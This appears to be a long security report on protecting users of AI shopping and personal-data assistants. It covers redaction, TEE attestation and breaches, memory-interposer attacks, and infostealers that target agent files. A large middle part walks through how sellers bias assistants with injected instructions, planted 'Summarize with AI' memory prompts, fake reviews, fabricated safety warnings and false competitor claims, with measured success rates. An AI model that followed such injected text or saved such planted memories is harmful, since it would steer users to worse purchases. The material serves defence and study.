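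The results are weaker for real services, which are closest to a personal-data assistant's work. In nine tasks with Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, leakage fell only from 0.433 to 0.347. Much of the overall improvement came from purpose-built shopping, messaging and health apps, where leakage fell from 1.000 to 0.217. A real mailbox lists the message the agent needs among others about money, illness and legal trouble. Nine tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a designer should expect an improvement closer to the smaller one. CAPED also treats as public any screen it doesn't recognise, so an unfamiliar health app could be fully visible to the remote agent.

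CAPED also makes the agent less useful. With it, the agent completed 64 of the 116 ordinary Android tasks, down from 77. It failed 19 tasks that it had completed without CAPED and completed 6 that it had failed. If CAPED made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.5% of the time. Shen and colleagues inspected the 19 failures and attributed some to faults in the test environment. When CAPED was responsible, it had usually led the agent to take different actions or used up its steps, and had seldom hidden a button the agent needed. CAPED might reduce a stronger agent's performance less.

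CAPED's delay is tolerable for errands. It accounted for about 2.3 of the 10.8 seconds each step took, plus 5.7 seconds at the start of each task. But the prototype didn't run on a phone, so these figures don't show how fast it would be on one or how much battery it would use.

### What the monitor order can do without

The woman's laptop can remove a great deal from the request before a cloud model receives it.

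| Detail | What the laptop can send instead | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Her name and the clinic's | Placeholders | None |
| Address and card | Nothing, because local software enters them at the shop | None, if the shop delivers to her area |
| Appointment on the 20th, absence on the 9th and 10th | "Delivery by the 12th", or nothing if the laptop checks the dates | None |
| Arm measurement of 36 cm | "Large cuff", or nothing if the laptop compares the sizes | None, if the product pages give the cuff's range |
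| An irregular heartbeat, if she has one | A request for monitors tested for it | Worse advice if the laptop leaves it out |
| The fact that she wants a blood-pressure monitor | Nothing | The task fails |

The provider still learns that someone using her account wants a blood-pressure monitor. Removing details from each request does little to stop the provider from linking her requests over several months.

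A designer can work out this table in advance because the task is narrow. Shen and colleagues found that open-ended requests, such as finding a recent receipt, caused much of the remaining leakage. If the woman asks whether anything in her mail should be mentioned to the doctor, the laptop can't safely remove much, because any message might matter. If her local model isn't good enough to answer, the cloud model needs to read her mailbox.

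### How a client checks a sealed server

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how providers use TEEs to offer such a service. The protected machine proves which software it is running before the laptop sends it any mail.

1. The processor computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads into the protected area. This fingerprint is known as the measurement.

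2. The software creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in the protected area, and anyone may have the public key.

3. The laptop sends a random number. The hardware returns an attestation, which we can write as $\mathrm{Sign}_k(H(s), p, n)$, where $H(s)$ is the measurement of software $s$, $p$ is the public key and $n$ is the laptop's random number. The signing key $k$ belongs to the hardware, and the chip maker vouches for it.

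4. The laptop checks the signature and its own random number, then looks for the measurement in a public log of approved software. Outsiders can examine the source code of that software and build it themselves to see whether they get the same measurement.

5. The laptop encrypts the mail with $p$. A reseller can pass the request on but can't read it, because only the software in the protected area holds the matching private key. That software decrypts the mail, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the laptop.

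If the published code deletes each request and the measurement matches that code, the woman has technical evidence of zero data retention as well as the provider's promise.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for requests too demanding for the user's device, follows this pattern. The device encrypts requests only for servers whose software appears in a public log, and Apple publishes the software for outsiders to inspect. By Apple's account, the servers keep nothing after answering and give its staff no way to log in and read a request. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, also makes the device verify a protected environment before sending data, and runs its models on Google's own chips. Each company designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service. Even when outsiders can inspect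 the software, users still have to trust that the company hasn't built a chip that signs false statements.

Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice instead use protection built into Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, after white papers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The loss of speed seems small. OLLM (2025), which resells access to Phala's models, puts it at 0.5% to 5%, although this is a sales claim in a press release.

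### Gaps in the checks

The steps depend on one another, so a mistake in any of them can undo the protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a mistake in step 3. Before the audit, WhatsApp's attestation included neither a timestamp nor a random number from the client. An attacker who broke into a protected machine once could have saved its attestation and keys, and used them to impersonate it indefinitely.

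Venice's mistake was to leave the key for encrypting answers outside the encrypted part of the request. The laptop has to tell the server which key to use, but Venice's own server rewrote that key every time. According to Miller, a Venice employee or an intruder could have substituted their own key and read the answers. An independent researcher reported the flaw in November 2026. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed it.

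An attestation also shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models inside the protected area. On 8 November, the intruder could have observed requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. The measurement could still have matched the approved software, because that software contained the flaw. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users, as well as chat histories and other data from 18 agents that ran outside the protected area.

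Miller traces the break-in to two mistakes. NEAR AI had never set a password for SGLang's administrative functions, one of which could run code sent to it. A flaw in NEAR AI's own software then let outside requests reach those functions. Because the code and settings were public, teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had noticed the missing password in August, but it had overlooked both the function that could run code and the flaw that exposed it. Public code lets outsiders look for such problems, though attackers can read it too. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice rely on.

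### What happened at Phala

Phala sells only inference in TEEs, so its breach is the most direct test of this remedy. ENTER.CO reports that the compromised server ran DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 and that the attacker also obtained application credentials. Phala says on its page for this model that it runs in a TEE, and offers an attestation for users to verify.

The attack affected requests to a service sold as protected, but Miller reports that the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker had also broken into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller argues that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack, which is plausible but doesn't help the customers whose requests were affected. A client that refuses to send data without a valid attestation might have detected the bypass if the developer mode changed the measurement,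 but people who buy access through an aggregator often leave such checks to others.

A developer had previously reported similar problems with production traffic passing through Phala software in a development mode. In a separate incident in June 2026, Phala found that an attacker had changed the start-up scripts on other customers' protected machines and copied their secrets. Phala says its hardware protection and attestations were unaffected. The weakness was in the company's controls over who could change those scripts.

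Miller's list of the three providers that OpenRouter removed differs from ENTER.CO's, but both include Phala. Miller also found that OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and sent it none after 11 November. TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so finding one among the three is striking. But one case isn't enough to show that TEEs make a provider less safe. Phala is a small company that made serious operating mistakes, and those mistakes would have exposed its customers without a TEE too.

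### Attacks on the memory

Other attacks defeat the hardware itself. A processor encrypts the data it writes to its memory chips, but an attacker who inserts a small device called an interposer between the processor and the memory can learn from the encrypted data or tamper with it.

| Attack | Date | Target | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory | An interposer on the memory connection |
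| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Processors with DDR4 memory | Physical access to the machine |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | The latest TEEs from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, with DDR5 memory | An interposer and control of the operating system's core |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | An interposer and control of the server |

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a cheap, simple attack that takes three minutes. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop replays old encrypted data to the processor.

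WireTap extracted the key that Intel's hardware uses to sign attestations, which made it possible to forge them. Physical attacks are therefore more serious than they first appear, because someone who opens one server and extracts its key may be able to make an unprotected computer elsewhere pass as a protected one. The woman's laptop would find a valid signature and an approved measurement, and would then encrypt her mail with the attacker's key.

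Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by pointing out that they don't promise protection against someone with physical access to the memory. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand exactly that kind of access. The chip makers are entitled to limit their promise, but a provider whose staff can open the machine then can't advertise that the hardware protects customers from the provider itself.

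After WireTap, Phala (2025) stopped using SGX and moved to Intel TDX and Nvidia's equivalent. TEE.fail defeated both less than a month later. Phala (2025) then told customers that they were still fully protected and didn't need to do anything, but acknowledged that an attestation doesn't prove where a machine is. Secret Labs, which also operates TEEs, argues that soldering wires to a server is "effectively impossible" in a data centre with controlled access.

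This argument is reasonable for a small provider that rents machines from a large cloud company. The provider's employees can't reach the memory, and the cloud company's employees would have to evade their employer's controls. But the woman then relies on guards and locked doors as well as the chip. The argument fails for a provider that keeps servers in its own building, and it would fail for the home-based resellers that Moore's team traced if they bought such hardware.

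The laptop would therefore need evidence of where the server is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestations for Intel's and AMD's TEEs contained no real endorsement from the operator. Secret Labs, Phala, Near and other operators set up Proof of Cloud, in which members verify that one another's servers are in data centres that prevent physical access. The members have a common interest in appearing secure, so an independent inspector would be more convincing. Until such evidence is routine, the laptop should remove what it can from each request, because a forged attestation can't expose an arm measurement that never left the device.

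## How do sellers and fake reviewers bias advice without breaking in?

Even if the woman's health note never leaves her laptop and her assistant can do nothing she hasn't approved, a seller can get her to buy the wrong blood-pressure monitor by publishing material that the assistant reads and relies on. The result is a gamed recommendation, meaning advice that someone has biased with content or ratings made to move a ranking. The seller doesn't need to break in, and often doesn't need to give the model any instructions.

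The adversary may be a seller, a firm that sellers pay to get their products into AI answers, or a merchant who sells reviews in bulk. They want the woman's assistant to choose one product over the others. They can read public pages, including competitors' listings. They can also write listings, web pages and forum posts, and post reviews from as many accounts as they can get. They control nothing on the laptop or the model provider's servers, and they never see her records.

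### Instructions and misinformation

Misinformation works when the model accepts it as true, unlike an instruction, which works when the model follows it. To tell them apart, a designer can imagine a model that never follows instructions in outside text but still uses the text as evidence about the world. Any misleading text that would change this model's choice is misinformation.

| Text | What it needs from the model | Verdict |
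|---|---|---|
| A listing that describes a monitor accurately and directs AI assistants to recommend it | Obedience | Instruction |
| A listing that claims a 32 cm cuff fits a 42 cm arm | Belief | Misinformation |
| A false review that ends by urging other buyers to avoid a rival | Belief in the story | Misinformation |
| Paid reviews that contain only true statements | Belief that independent customers wrote them | Misinformation about the speaker |
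| A buying guide that ranks memory size above accuracy | Acceptance of a bad criterion | Unclear |

Neither a text's grammar nor its accuracy is enough to tell an injected instruction from misinformation, because honest reviewers also tell people what to avoid and an accurate listing can carry an instruction. A misleading buying guide is the hardest case because it both makes a claim about what matters and gives a rule for choosing. It would mislead a human reader in the same way, which is a good reason to count it as misinformation.

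Injection filters screen for text written to command the model. They can catch the first listing in the table but aren't designed to flag the others, which resemble the material an assistant is supposed to read. A filter that blocked everything persuasive would remove honest reviews too.

### What sways a shopping assistant

Companies tailored their pages to AI search before AI agents did much shopping. Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice generative engine optimisation in a paper presented in 2024. The same year, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr found that text on a web page could make working AI search products promote one seller's goods and disparage a competitor's. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, compare the result to a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller has a reason to manipulate the assistant, but as more of them do, it recommends all their products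 less often.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) later measured how agents respond to ordinary features of a shop. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, agents chose among eight products on a mock website, with each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges varied at random. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an extra 0.1 stars raised the share to 15–20%, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised it to 20–43%, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%.

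The researchers also had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one added almost 24 percentage points to the product's share of purchases. This is hard to call an attack, since a seller may describe a product as attractively as the facts allow.

Buecheler and colleagues measured such influence in money. They showed a model two equivalent products, added one sentence of marketing to the first, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of added text each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their worth ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or about $1 to $13 on a $60 monitor. One of the most valuable presented the same return rate in two ways, giving the share of buyers who keep the favoured product and the share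 who return the other.

These tests mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, and the exact figures won't last. An update to one model moved its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. Most requests were also vague. When Allouah and colleagues told the agent to prioritise price, the shop's badge mattered much less. Liu likewise found that sponsored labels had little effect on agents told to choose the cheapest suitable option. The woman would be better protected if she asked for a clinically validated monitor with a cuff for a 36 cm arm than if she asked for a good one.

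### A seller's instructions and the user's own reasons

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied providers who do write instructions for the assistant. (The research group is separate from those behind StakeBench and the OpenClaw tests.) In 144 situations, an assistant running on GPT-5 could recommend one of three options to a simulated user. In text attached to its own option, one provider told the assistant to keep that option in focus, connect it to what the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The provider knew nothing about the user and changed no facts about the options.

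The researchers tried this in three existing designs for proactive assistants, which make suggestions without waiting for a request. Six models simulated the user. On average, the share of users who chose the provider's option rose from 10% to 87% in one design, 16% to 63% in another, and 27% to 61% in the third. Users also chose options that were weaker and more expensive than their rivals more often than before, though still less often than good ones.

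Much of the persuasion came from linking the provider's option to the user's own circumstances. In the first design, with GPT-5 also playing the user, the provider's option was chosen 12% of the time with neutral text and 44% when the text only directed the assistant to focus on it. Also directing the assistant to connect the option with the user's needs raised this to 80%. The reasons had to be correct, since the user rejected every proposal that the researchers replayed with details that didn't match her.

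The woman's assistant might tell her that a monitor fits her 36 cm arm and will arrive around her trip. Both statements may be true, even though an equally suitable monitor costs $20 less. Only she has received her health note, so labels that control where data may flow have nothing to block.

The influence continued in longer conversations. In 25 tasks that asked the user to take on a commitment, such as an unpaid responsibility, the number of users who fully agreed rose from 2 to 6. The test was small and all the users in the study were simulated, so the percentages don't predict how often people would give in. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, and newer models follow injected instructions less often. The attack depends on the model following those instructions, so a quarantined model that reduces each listing to a form would block most of it.

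### Memories planted by real companies

Ordinary businesses already write instructions to assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. They offered buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Free software lets any website add such a button.

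A planted memory persists like any other stored injection, so one click on a device maker's blog could still influence the woman's assistant months later. The button's request also reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so a common defence, distrusting only outside text, might miss it.

Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many changed a memory or a later recommendation. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells an assistant and tools for detecting these links, but the prompts leave little doubt about what the companies wanted. Designers can block this route fairly easily. The assistant should never save a memory from a request that a link filled in, and ordinary software should ask the user before storing a preference for a named company.

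### Products that don't exist

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television exposed firms that planted fake reviews online and got an invented brand into the top recommendations of leading Chinese assistants within hours. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, built a test based on this case. They collected search results for 225 real products and replaced the main brand with an invented one in stored copies of some of the pages. They then checked whether an assistant recommended the invented brand.

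With the top three results altered, 12 models recommended the invented brand in 13% to 74% of cases. A single altered page worked in up to 27% of cases when it was the top result, but had little effect in second place or lower. Models did better when they already had information about the real brands. They recommended fakes in 23% of cases for phones and computers, compared with 60% for food supplements. Their advice was therefore least reliable for unfamiliar products, which are the ones people most need advice about.

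Switching off reasoning reduced how often two models were fooled, by 18 and 9 percentage points. Answers that recommended a fake also tended to cite community discussions that did not appear in the pages.

The main test helped the attacker in one respect. It replaced the brand on a real page, which gave the fake product all the praise written about the real one and removed the real one from view. When Luo and Chen instead added a promotional paragraph and left the real brand in place, the attack was weaker on average. A review merchant usually has to compete with honest pages, so the results for added paragraphs are probably closer to what the woman's assistant would face.

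### Fabricated safety warnings

Sellers can also steer an assistant away from their rivals by planting reviews that report safety hazards. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, gave six models pages of reviews for ten kinds of travel service, such as diving centres and taxi drivers. A quarter of the reviews on each page were planted. These reported a safety hazard at the established businesses and recommended an invented competitor, but contained no instructions to the model.

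The planted warnings led the assistant to recommend the invented business in 60% of cases. The researchers compared these warnings with reviews that accused the established businesses of unethical conduct, and with a conventional prompt injection. They also ran each planted text through two injection detectors that companies use in their products.

| Planted text | Success with no filter | Success behind ProtectAI's detector | Success behind Lakera Guard |
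|---|---|---|---|
| False safety warning | 60.4% | 60.4% | 47.1% |
| Instruction to the model | 66.0% | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| Accusation of unethical conduct | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

(The last two columns multiply the success rate by the share of texts that passed the detector. This assumes that the texts that pass are as persuasive as the ones that don't.)

Zendel and colleagues argue that the attack exploits the caution that developers train into models, and there is good evidence for this. On four of the six models, at least 97% of successful safety warnings worked by making the assistant rule out the honest businesses. But caution isn't the only weakness. Planted reviews that compared specific qualities of the businesses averaged 69% success across the six models, while false endorsements by institutions and safety warnings each averaged 66%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model,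 was clearly more vulnerable to warnings, at 22.5% compared with 9.3% for comparisons and 4.0% for endorsements. General praise for the invented business worked in only 6.8% of cases, so a specific false claim seems to matter most, whether or not it concerns safety.

The attack also worked on finished products. The researchers put a page online and asked each of four browser assistants for a recommendation 20 times. Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Brave's assistant chose the invented business every time, Perplexity's Comet did so in 60% of attempts, and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. The page was the only evidence these assistants had. When a search program first had to select pages from a mostly clean collection, the attack's success rate ranged from 1% to 57%, depending mainly on whether the program picked a page with planted reviews.

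This attack should work well on health devices, although nobody has tested it there. A few fake reviews could claim that the best monitor's battery overheats, and a cautious assistant might drop the monitor from its list without checking the claim.

### False claims about a competitor

A seller without review accounts can still put a false claim in their own listing. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested this mainly with software packages. An agent had to choose between two packages, and the description of one contained a false claim, for example that development of the other had stopped. The catalogue's own data favoured the honest package.

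Across 13 models, the agent chose the dishonest package in 426 of 840 decisions, or 51%. GPT-5.5 never chose it in 24 decisions, but Claude Opus 5 chose it in 10 of 24. Opus 5 resists injected instructions unusually well, so even this small sample suggests that such resistance doesn't extend to false claims.

The results for consumer products depend on whether the agent can check the claim. False claims in Amazon listings changed only 3% to 7% of choices when star rating was the criterion. In a second set of shopping scenarios, the seller claimed that a cheaper product had gone out of production and that its own was the successor. No field in the listing could contradict this, and the agent switched in 39 of 75 cases. Louck and colleagues present these scenarios as another group's work, but the entry in their reference list has the same three authors as their own paper, so the scenarios aren't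 an independent check.

Louck and colleagues also examined twelve published defences and found that each checks where a text came from, how much it affected the decision, or whether the resulting action serves the user. A false claim in a seller's listing passes all three checks, because the listing is a legitimate source, product descriptions are supposed to affect the choice, and the user did ask for a purchase. CaMeL, one of the twelve, misses the claim for the same reason that it can't catch a false cuff size in the right format.

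They propose checking instead whether the speaker is entitled to make the claim. A seller may describe its own monitor but isn't entitled to announce that a competitor has withdrawn one. Software can check this without finding out whether the claim is true, because the catalogue records who wrote each listing. In their system, a separate model looks for claims about other products, ordinary software deletes any sentence that makes one, and the agent chooses again. Of the 426 successful attacks, 44 still succeeded after the deletion. Some of these weren't caused by the deleted sentence, since models picked the dishonest package in 28 of the 426 cases even when its whole description was removed.

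### What a hundred fake reviews buy

Readers trust a large number of reviews because they assume that each comes from a different customer. Suppose a product has $n$ honest reviews, and a share $p$ of them is positive. If the seller adds $f$ fake positive reviews, the positive share becomes $(np+f)/(n+f)$. Setting this equal to the seller's target $q$ and solving for $f$ gives

$$f=\frac{n(q-p)}{1-q}.$$

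The cost depends on what the seller pays for each reviewer's identity. In the table below, an account that anyone can open costs $1. If the shop accepts reviews only from buyers, the seller has an accomplice buy the $60 monitor, loses about $9 in commission and $5 in postage, and recovers the rest. A review then costs $14. (All these prices are invented.)

| Honest reviews | Positive share before | Positive share after | Fake reviews needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $14 each |
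|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 80% | 50 | $50 | $700 |
| 100 | 70% | 85% | 100 | $100 | $1,400 |
| 100 | 70% | 95% | 500 | $500 | $7,000 |
| 2,000 | 70% | 85% | 2,000 | $2,000 | $28,000 |

If the seller earns $20 on each monitor, raising the score from 70% to 85% at the higher price pays for itself after 70 extra sales. Near-perfect scores are much more expensive, which is one reason to be less suspicious of a 95% score on a product with thousands of reviews than on one with twenty.

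Sabotaging a rival can take fewer fake accounts than promoting a product. Lowering a rival with 100 reviews from 85% positive to 70% takes 22 fake negative reviews, while raising a product with 100 reviews from 70% to 85% takes 100 fake positive ones. In the experiments by Allouah and colleagues, a difference of 0.1 stars raised a product's chance of selection by at least half. A product with 100 reviews and an average of 4.3 stars can gain that 0.1 with 17 fake five-star reviews.

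Many systems rely on a large number of participants because they expect only a few to be dishonest. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Microsoft researcher John Douceur showed that this fails if one participant can pose as many. He argued that a system can't prevent such impersonation without a trusted authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic conditions, such as everyone having similar resources and proving it at the same time. A shop that checks purchases is a weak version of this authority. It can't rule out fake customers, but it can make each one more expensive, which matters more now that a language model can write a hundred different reviews for almost nothing.

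Laws also add to the cost of fake reviews. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 forbids businesses to write, buy or sell them, and Britain introduced its own ban in April 2025. How much these laws add depends on the chance that an authority catches the seller, which is small for a merchant who works from another country under invented names.

The formula assumes a reader who counts reviews, but a language model reads their text, so a few reviews can sway it. Zendel and colleagues found that, on a page with 120 reviews, four planted reviews succeeded 74% of the time and 32 succeeded 78% of the time. Four verified purchases at $14 each cost $56, however many honest reviews there are. An assistant that lets a few vivid stories outweigh the rest loses most of the protection that many honest reviews provide. Designers should therefore have ordinary software calculate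 the averages and counts instead of letting the model form an impression from whichever reviews it happens to read.

### Which defences help?

Verified purchase helps against an attacker who needs hundreds of accounts, but it does little against one who needs four. It also covers only the shop's own reviews. In over half of the queries for which Luo and Chen collected search results, the first result was a page that any account holder could write to. Zendel and colleagues cite research on Yelp in which reviewers' behaviour was a much better guide to suspicious reviews than their language. Review platforms can see that behaviour, but an assistant that reads only the text can't tell that somebody opened ten accounts in one afternoon. A shop could pass on such warning signs, although it also earns commission on the sales that fake reviews produce.

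Requiring independent support can work well when the requirement is narrow. Zendel and colleagues added a rule to the assistant's instructions that let it mention an unconfirmed safety claim but required independent support before it ruled out a business because of that claim. In 450 tests on three models, the attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%, and the assistant still mentioned the hazard in 98% of its answers. That's important for a medical device because the first honest buyer to report a dangerous fault will also lack corroboration, and the woman should still hear about it.

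The attacker in those tests didn't know about the rule. Based on Douceur's argument, an informed attacker would probably supply the corroboration from more accounts on more websites. Zendel and colleagues leave this case open. Requiring broader agreement can also block legitimate advice: Luo and Chen tested two filters that required a recommendation to match other evidence, and these reduced attacks only by also suppressing 52% to 79% of legitimate recommendations. It is better to use a source that the seller can't write to. For the monitor, this means relying on an independent list of validated devices, however many forum posts agree with one another.

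There is little evidence that telling the model to discount claims it can't verify helps. In Luo and Chen's test, a prompt that urged scepticism made the closed models recommend fakes 24 percentage points more often on average. Louck and colleagues labelled every product description as its publisher's own statement, and the attack still succeeded in all 72 cases. The agent repeated the label and then reasoned from the claim as if it were established. A general warning that descriptions were unverified reduced the number of successful attacks to 51 of 72.

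Deleting the offending sentence stopped all 72 attacks on the same model. On honest listings, the deletion changed 2.6% of the agent's choices with that model and 0.9% with another. Software should therefore remove claims about competitors instead of asking the model to ignore them. This would also delete truthful warnings about a rival's product unless the designer exempts recognised safety bodies, and it wouldn't catch sellers' lies about their own products, such as a claim that a 32 cm cuff fits a 42 cm arm.

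The remaining defense is to show the user the evidence. A written explanation from the assistant isn't enough, because models that recommended fakes also made up discussions to support them, and reasons that fitted the simulated users' own lives persuaded them most easily in the October study. The woman needs to see evidence that the model didn't write. Besides the source of each fact, the confirmation screen can show her the two next-best monitors, with their prices and numbers of verified reviews. If a safety claim counted against one of them, the screen can show how many accounts made the claim and when those accounts were created. She might still choose badly, but she could notice that the assistant had rejected the cheapest validated monitor because of three reviews from the same week.

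These measures suit the monitor because questions about its most important qualities have definite answers. They would help much less with choosing a restaurant, because no independent list settles which one is good. Luo and Chen's models recommended invented restaurants in 82% of cases.

### When the assistant's maker sells placement

The company behind the assistant can bias its advice more easily than any seller. It reads the whole request, writes the model's standing instructions and controls the answer, so it doesn't need to plant reviews. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* observes that Google and Meta make their money from advertising and Amazon from placement in its marketplace, and predicts that advertising will be central to how assistants earn money. Privacy International wants users to be able to tell whether a partnership or paid promotion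 has influenced what they see.

When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from answers, not let them influence recommendations, and keep them away from sensitive topics such as health. These safeguards are sensible for a chatbot that displays an advertisement below its reply, but harder to apply to an agent that buys one monitor and displays nothing else. The woman's request is both a shopping task and a health matter, so the agent's maker also has to decide which rule applies.

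*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. Participants chose sponsored e-books much more often when an assistant promoted them in conversation than when a search page displayed them. The researchers also let participants choose between keeping the book and taking a dollar, and found no significant sign that the persuaded participants valued their books less. The experiments therefore show influence more clearly than harm. An e-book that a reader only half wanted is also a much smaller loss than a week of wrong readings.

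A maker can influence the choice through the questions its assistant asks. If the assistant asks the woman whether she wants to see her readings on her phone, but not whether she has an irregular heartbeat, her answers will point towards a connected monitor. Each question is reasonable, and the recommendation follows from her replies.

A designer who builds on another company's model can reduce this risk by ranking monitors with their own software. A company that makes both the model and the assistant can't use a technical barrier against itself, but it can promise that no payment affects the ranking and let outsiders test this by sending the same request many times, changing only which product is sponsored. Allouah and colleagues used essentially this method to measure the effect of a badge.

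## Why does a rooted device void the local-first guarantee?

Most of the protections for the woman's purchase run on her laptop. Software there keeps her arm measurement out of requests to the cloud model, checks the server's attestation, and shows her the evidence for a recommendation before she approves it. Someone who controls the laptop's operating system can disable all these protections and leave the screen looking normal.

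1. Under the local-first guarantee, readable copies of the private records exist only on the user's devices, and only programs she has chosen can open them.
2. The operating system enforces this.
3. Whoever has root, the system's highest privileges, controls the operating system.
4. They can therefore read the assistant's memory, use its keys, watch what the user types and change what she sees.
5. Encrypting the stored records doesn't stop them, because the assistant has to decrypt a record before it can use it.

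If these premises hold, no assistant can keep the guarantee on a device where an adversary has root. That conclusion is right for nearly every assistant, but the premises need some qualification, and what a designer can still offer depends on the exceptions.

### How far the premises hold

Local-first records are stored on every device the user syncs, so an attacker needs root on only one of them to get the records. Syncing protects the user from losing the records if a laptop is lost, but it also gives an attacker more devices to target.

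Operating systems enforce the guarantee much better on phones than on laptops. The Android Open Source Project's *Secure an Android device* describes a sandbox that confines almost all code above the kernel, the core of the system, so that one app can't normally open another's data. Google (2024) explains that desktop systems in Android's early days separated users from one another but did little to separate programs run by the same user. Windows and macOS have since added some barriers, but a program can still open most of the files that its user can. On a laptop, the guarantee may therefore fail even if nobody has root.

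Root gives an attacker nearly full control of the system. According to an older edition of the Android Open Source Project's documentation, Android doesn't stop a program with root from modifying the kernel or any other application, and root generally has full access to all applications' data. Current versions of Android restrict even many processes that run as root, so an attacker who takes over one of these may need another flaw to control the rest of the system, but someone who controls the kernel can switch the restrictions off.

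Keys are the main exception. In Google's *Android Keystore system*, an app never holds its own key. The app passes data to a system process for encryption or decryption, and the key can be bound to secure hardware. According to the Android Open Source Project, a small program outside Android holds the raw keys, and Android stores only encrypted copies that it can't decrypt. An attacker who takes over the app may be able to use its keys but can't extract them.

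While attackers have access to a compromised phone, they can download encrypted data to it and have its hardware decrypt the data there. *KeyDroid* (2025), a study of how Android apps store their keys, gives the example of an attacker who compromises a device but can't use its keys to decrypt data stored elsewhere. That is true only after the attacker has lost access to the device.

On a rooted device, protecting the encryption key doesn't protect the decrypted text. The Android Open Source Project's *System and kernel security* considers apps that keep their key on a server or derive it from a password. This helps while the key is absent, but the app eventually needs the key, and a root user can then read it. Even if hardware never releases the key, it has to return the decrypted health note to the assistant, which puts the note into the model's input. Someone with root access can then copy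 the note from memory.

An attacker with root access can also defeat the confirmation screen by altering the software that generates it. The woman would see a validated monitor at $60 but unknowingly approve something else.

### Who might control the device

People with very different aims can control a device, and not all of them need root.

| Who controls the device | Privileges | What they want | Does the argument from root apply? |
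|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who roots her own phone | Root | Features that the maker has blocked | Yes, but she isn't an adversary |
| Criminal whose malware has root | Root | Money, usually from many victims | Yes |
| Government using commercial spyware | Root or close to it | One person's messages, contacts and movements | Yes |
| Criminal whose malware runs as an ordinary program | The user's own | Money, usually from many victims | No, although the records may leak anyway |

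An owner who roots her phone takes over some of the system's duties, and any app she grants root access can read everything. The designer can reasonably warn her, but refusing to run on her phone would be hard to reconcile with the local-first ideal that users keep ultimate control of their data.

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell to governments for watching individuals. The best-known example, NSO Group's Pegasus, has exploited unpublished flaws in phones, sometimes without the victim clicking on anything. An assistant's developer can't repair such flaws, but a developer who advertises to journalists or dissidents should explain prominently that the threat model excludes this kind of spyware.

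Ordinary malware needs more thought, because designers may be tempted to exclude it with an argument about root that doesn't cover it. The kernel still works as intended, and the operating system could in principle deny the malware access to the assistant's files. On most laptops it doesn't, because both programs run with the woman's permissions. (A partner who knows the passcode is a separate case, since the partner uses the assistant itself.)

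### Malware that collects assistants' files

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, login sessions and other valuable files and sends them to a criminal. Early in 2026, Hudson Rock, a firm that tracks such thefts, found that one had copied a user's OpenClaw files, including the user's email address, a token for connecting to the agent, the device's private key and the agent's memory. Hudson Rock infers from the agent's instructions that the memory probably held private messages and calendar events.

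The thief may not have been looking for an AI agent. According to The Hacker News (2026), the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have used since 2018. It stole files and folders that looked sensitive and had no component written for OpenClaw.

Other criminals soon collected such files deliberately. Rubín's *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* reports that the security company Gen found AI tools on the collection lists of several infostealers. One of them, CallbackBeaver, targets Cursor and Claude, and Gen saw more than 5,000 samples of it in 30 days. The operators of many infostealers can target another agent by sending an updated list of folders to computers they have already infected.

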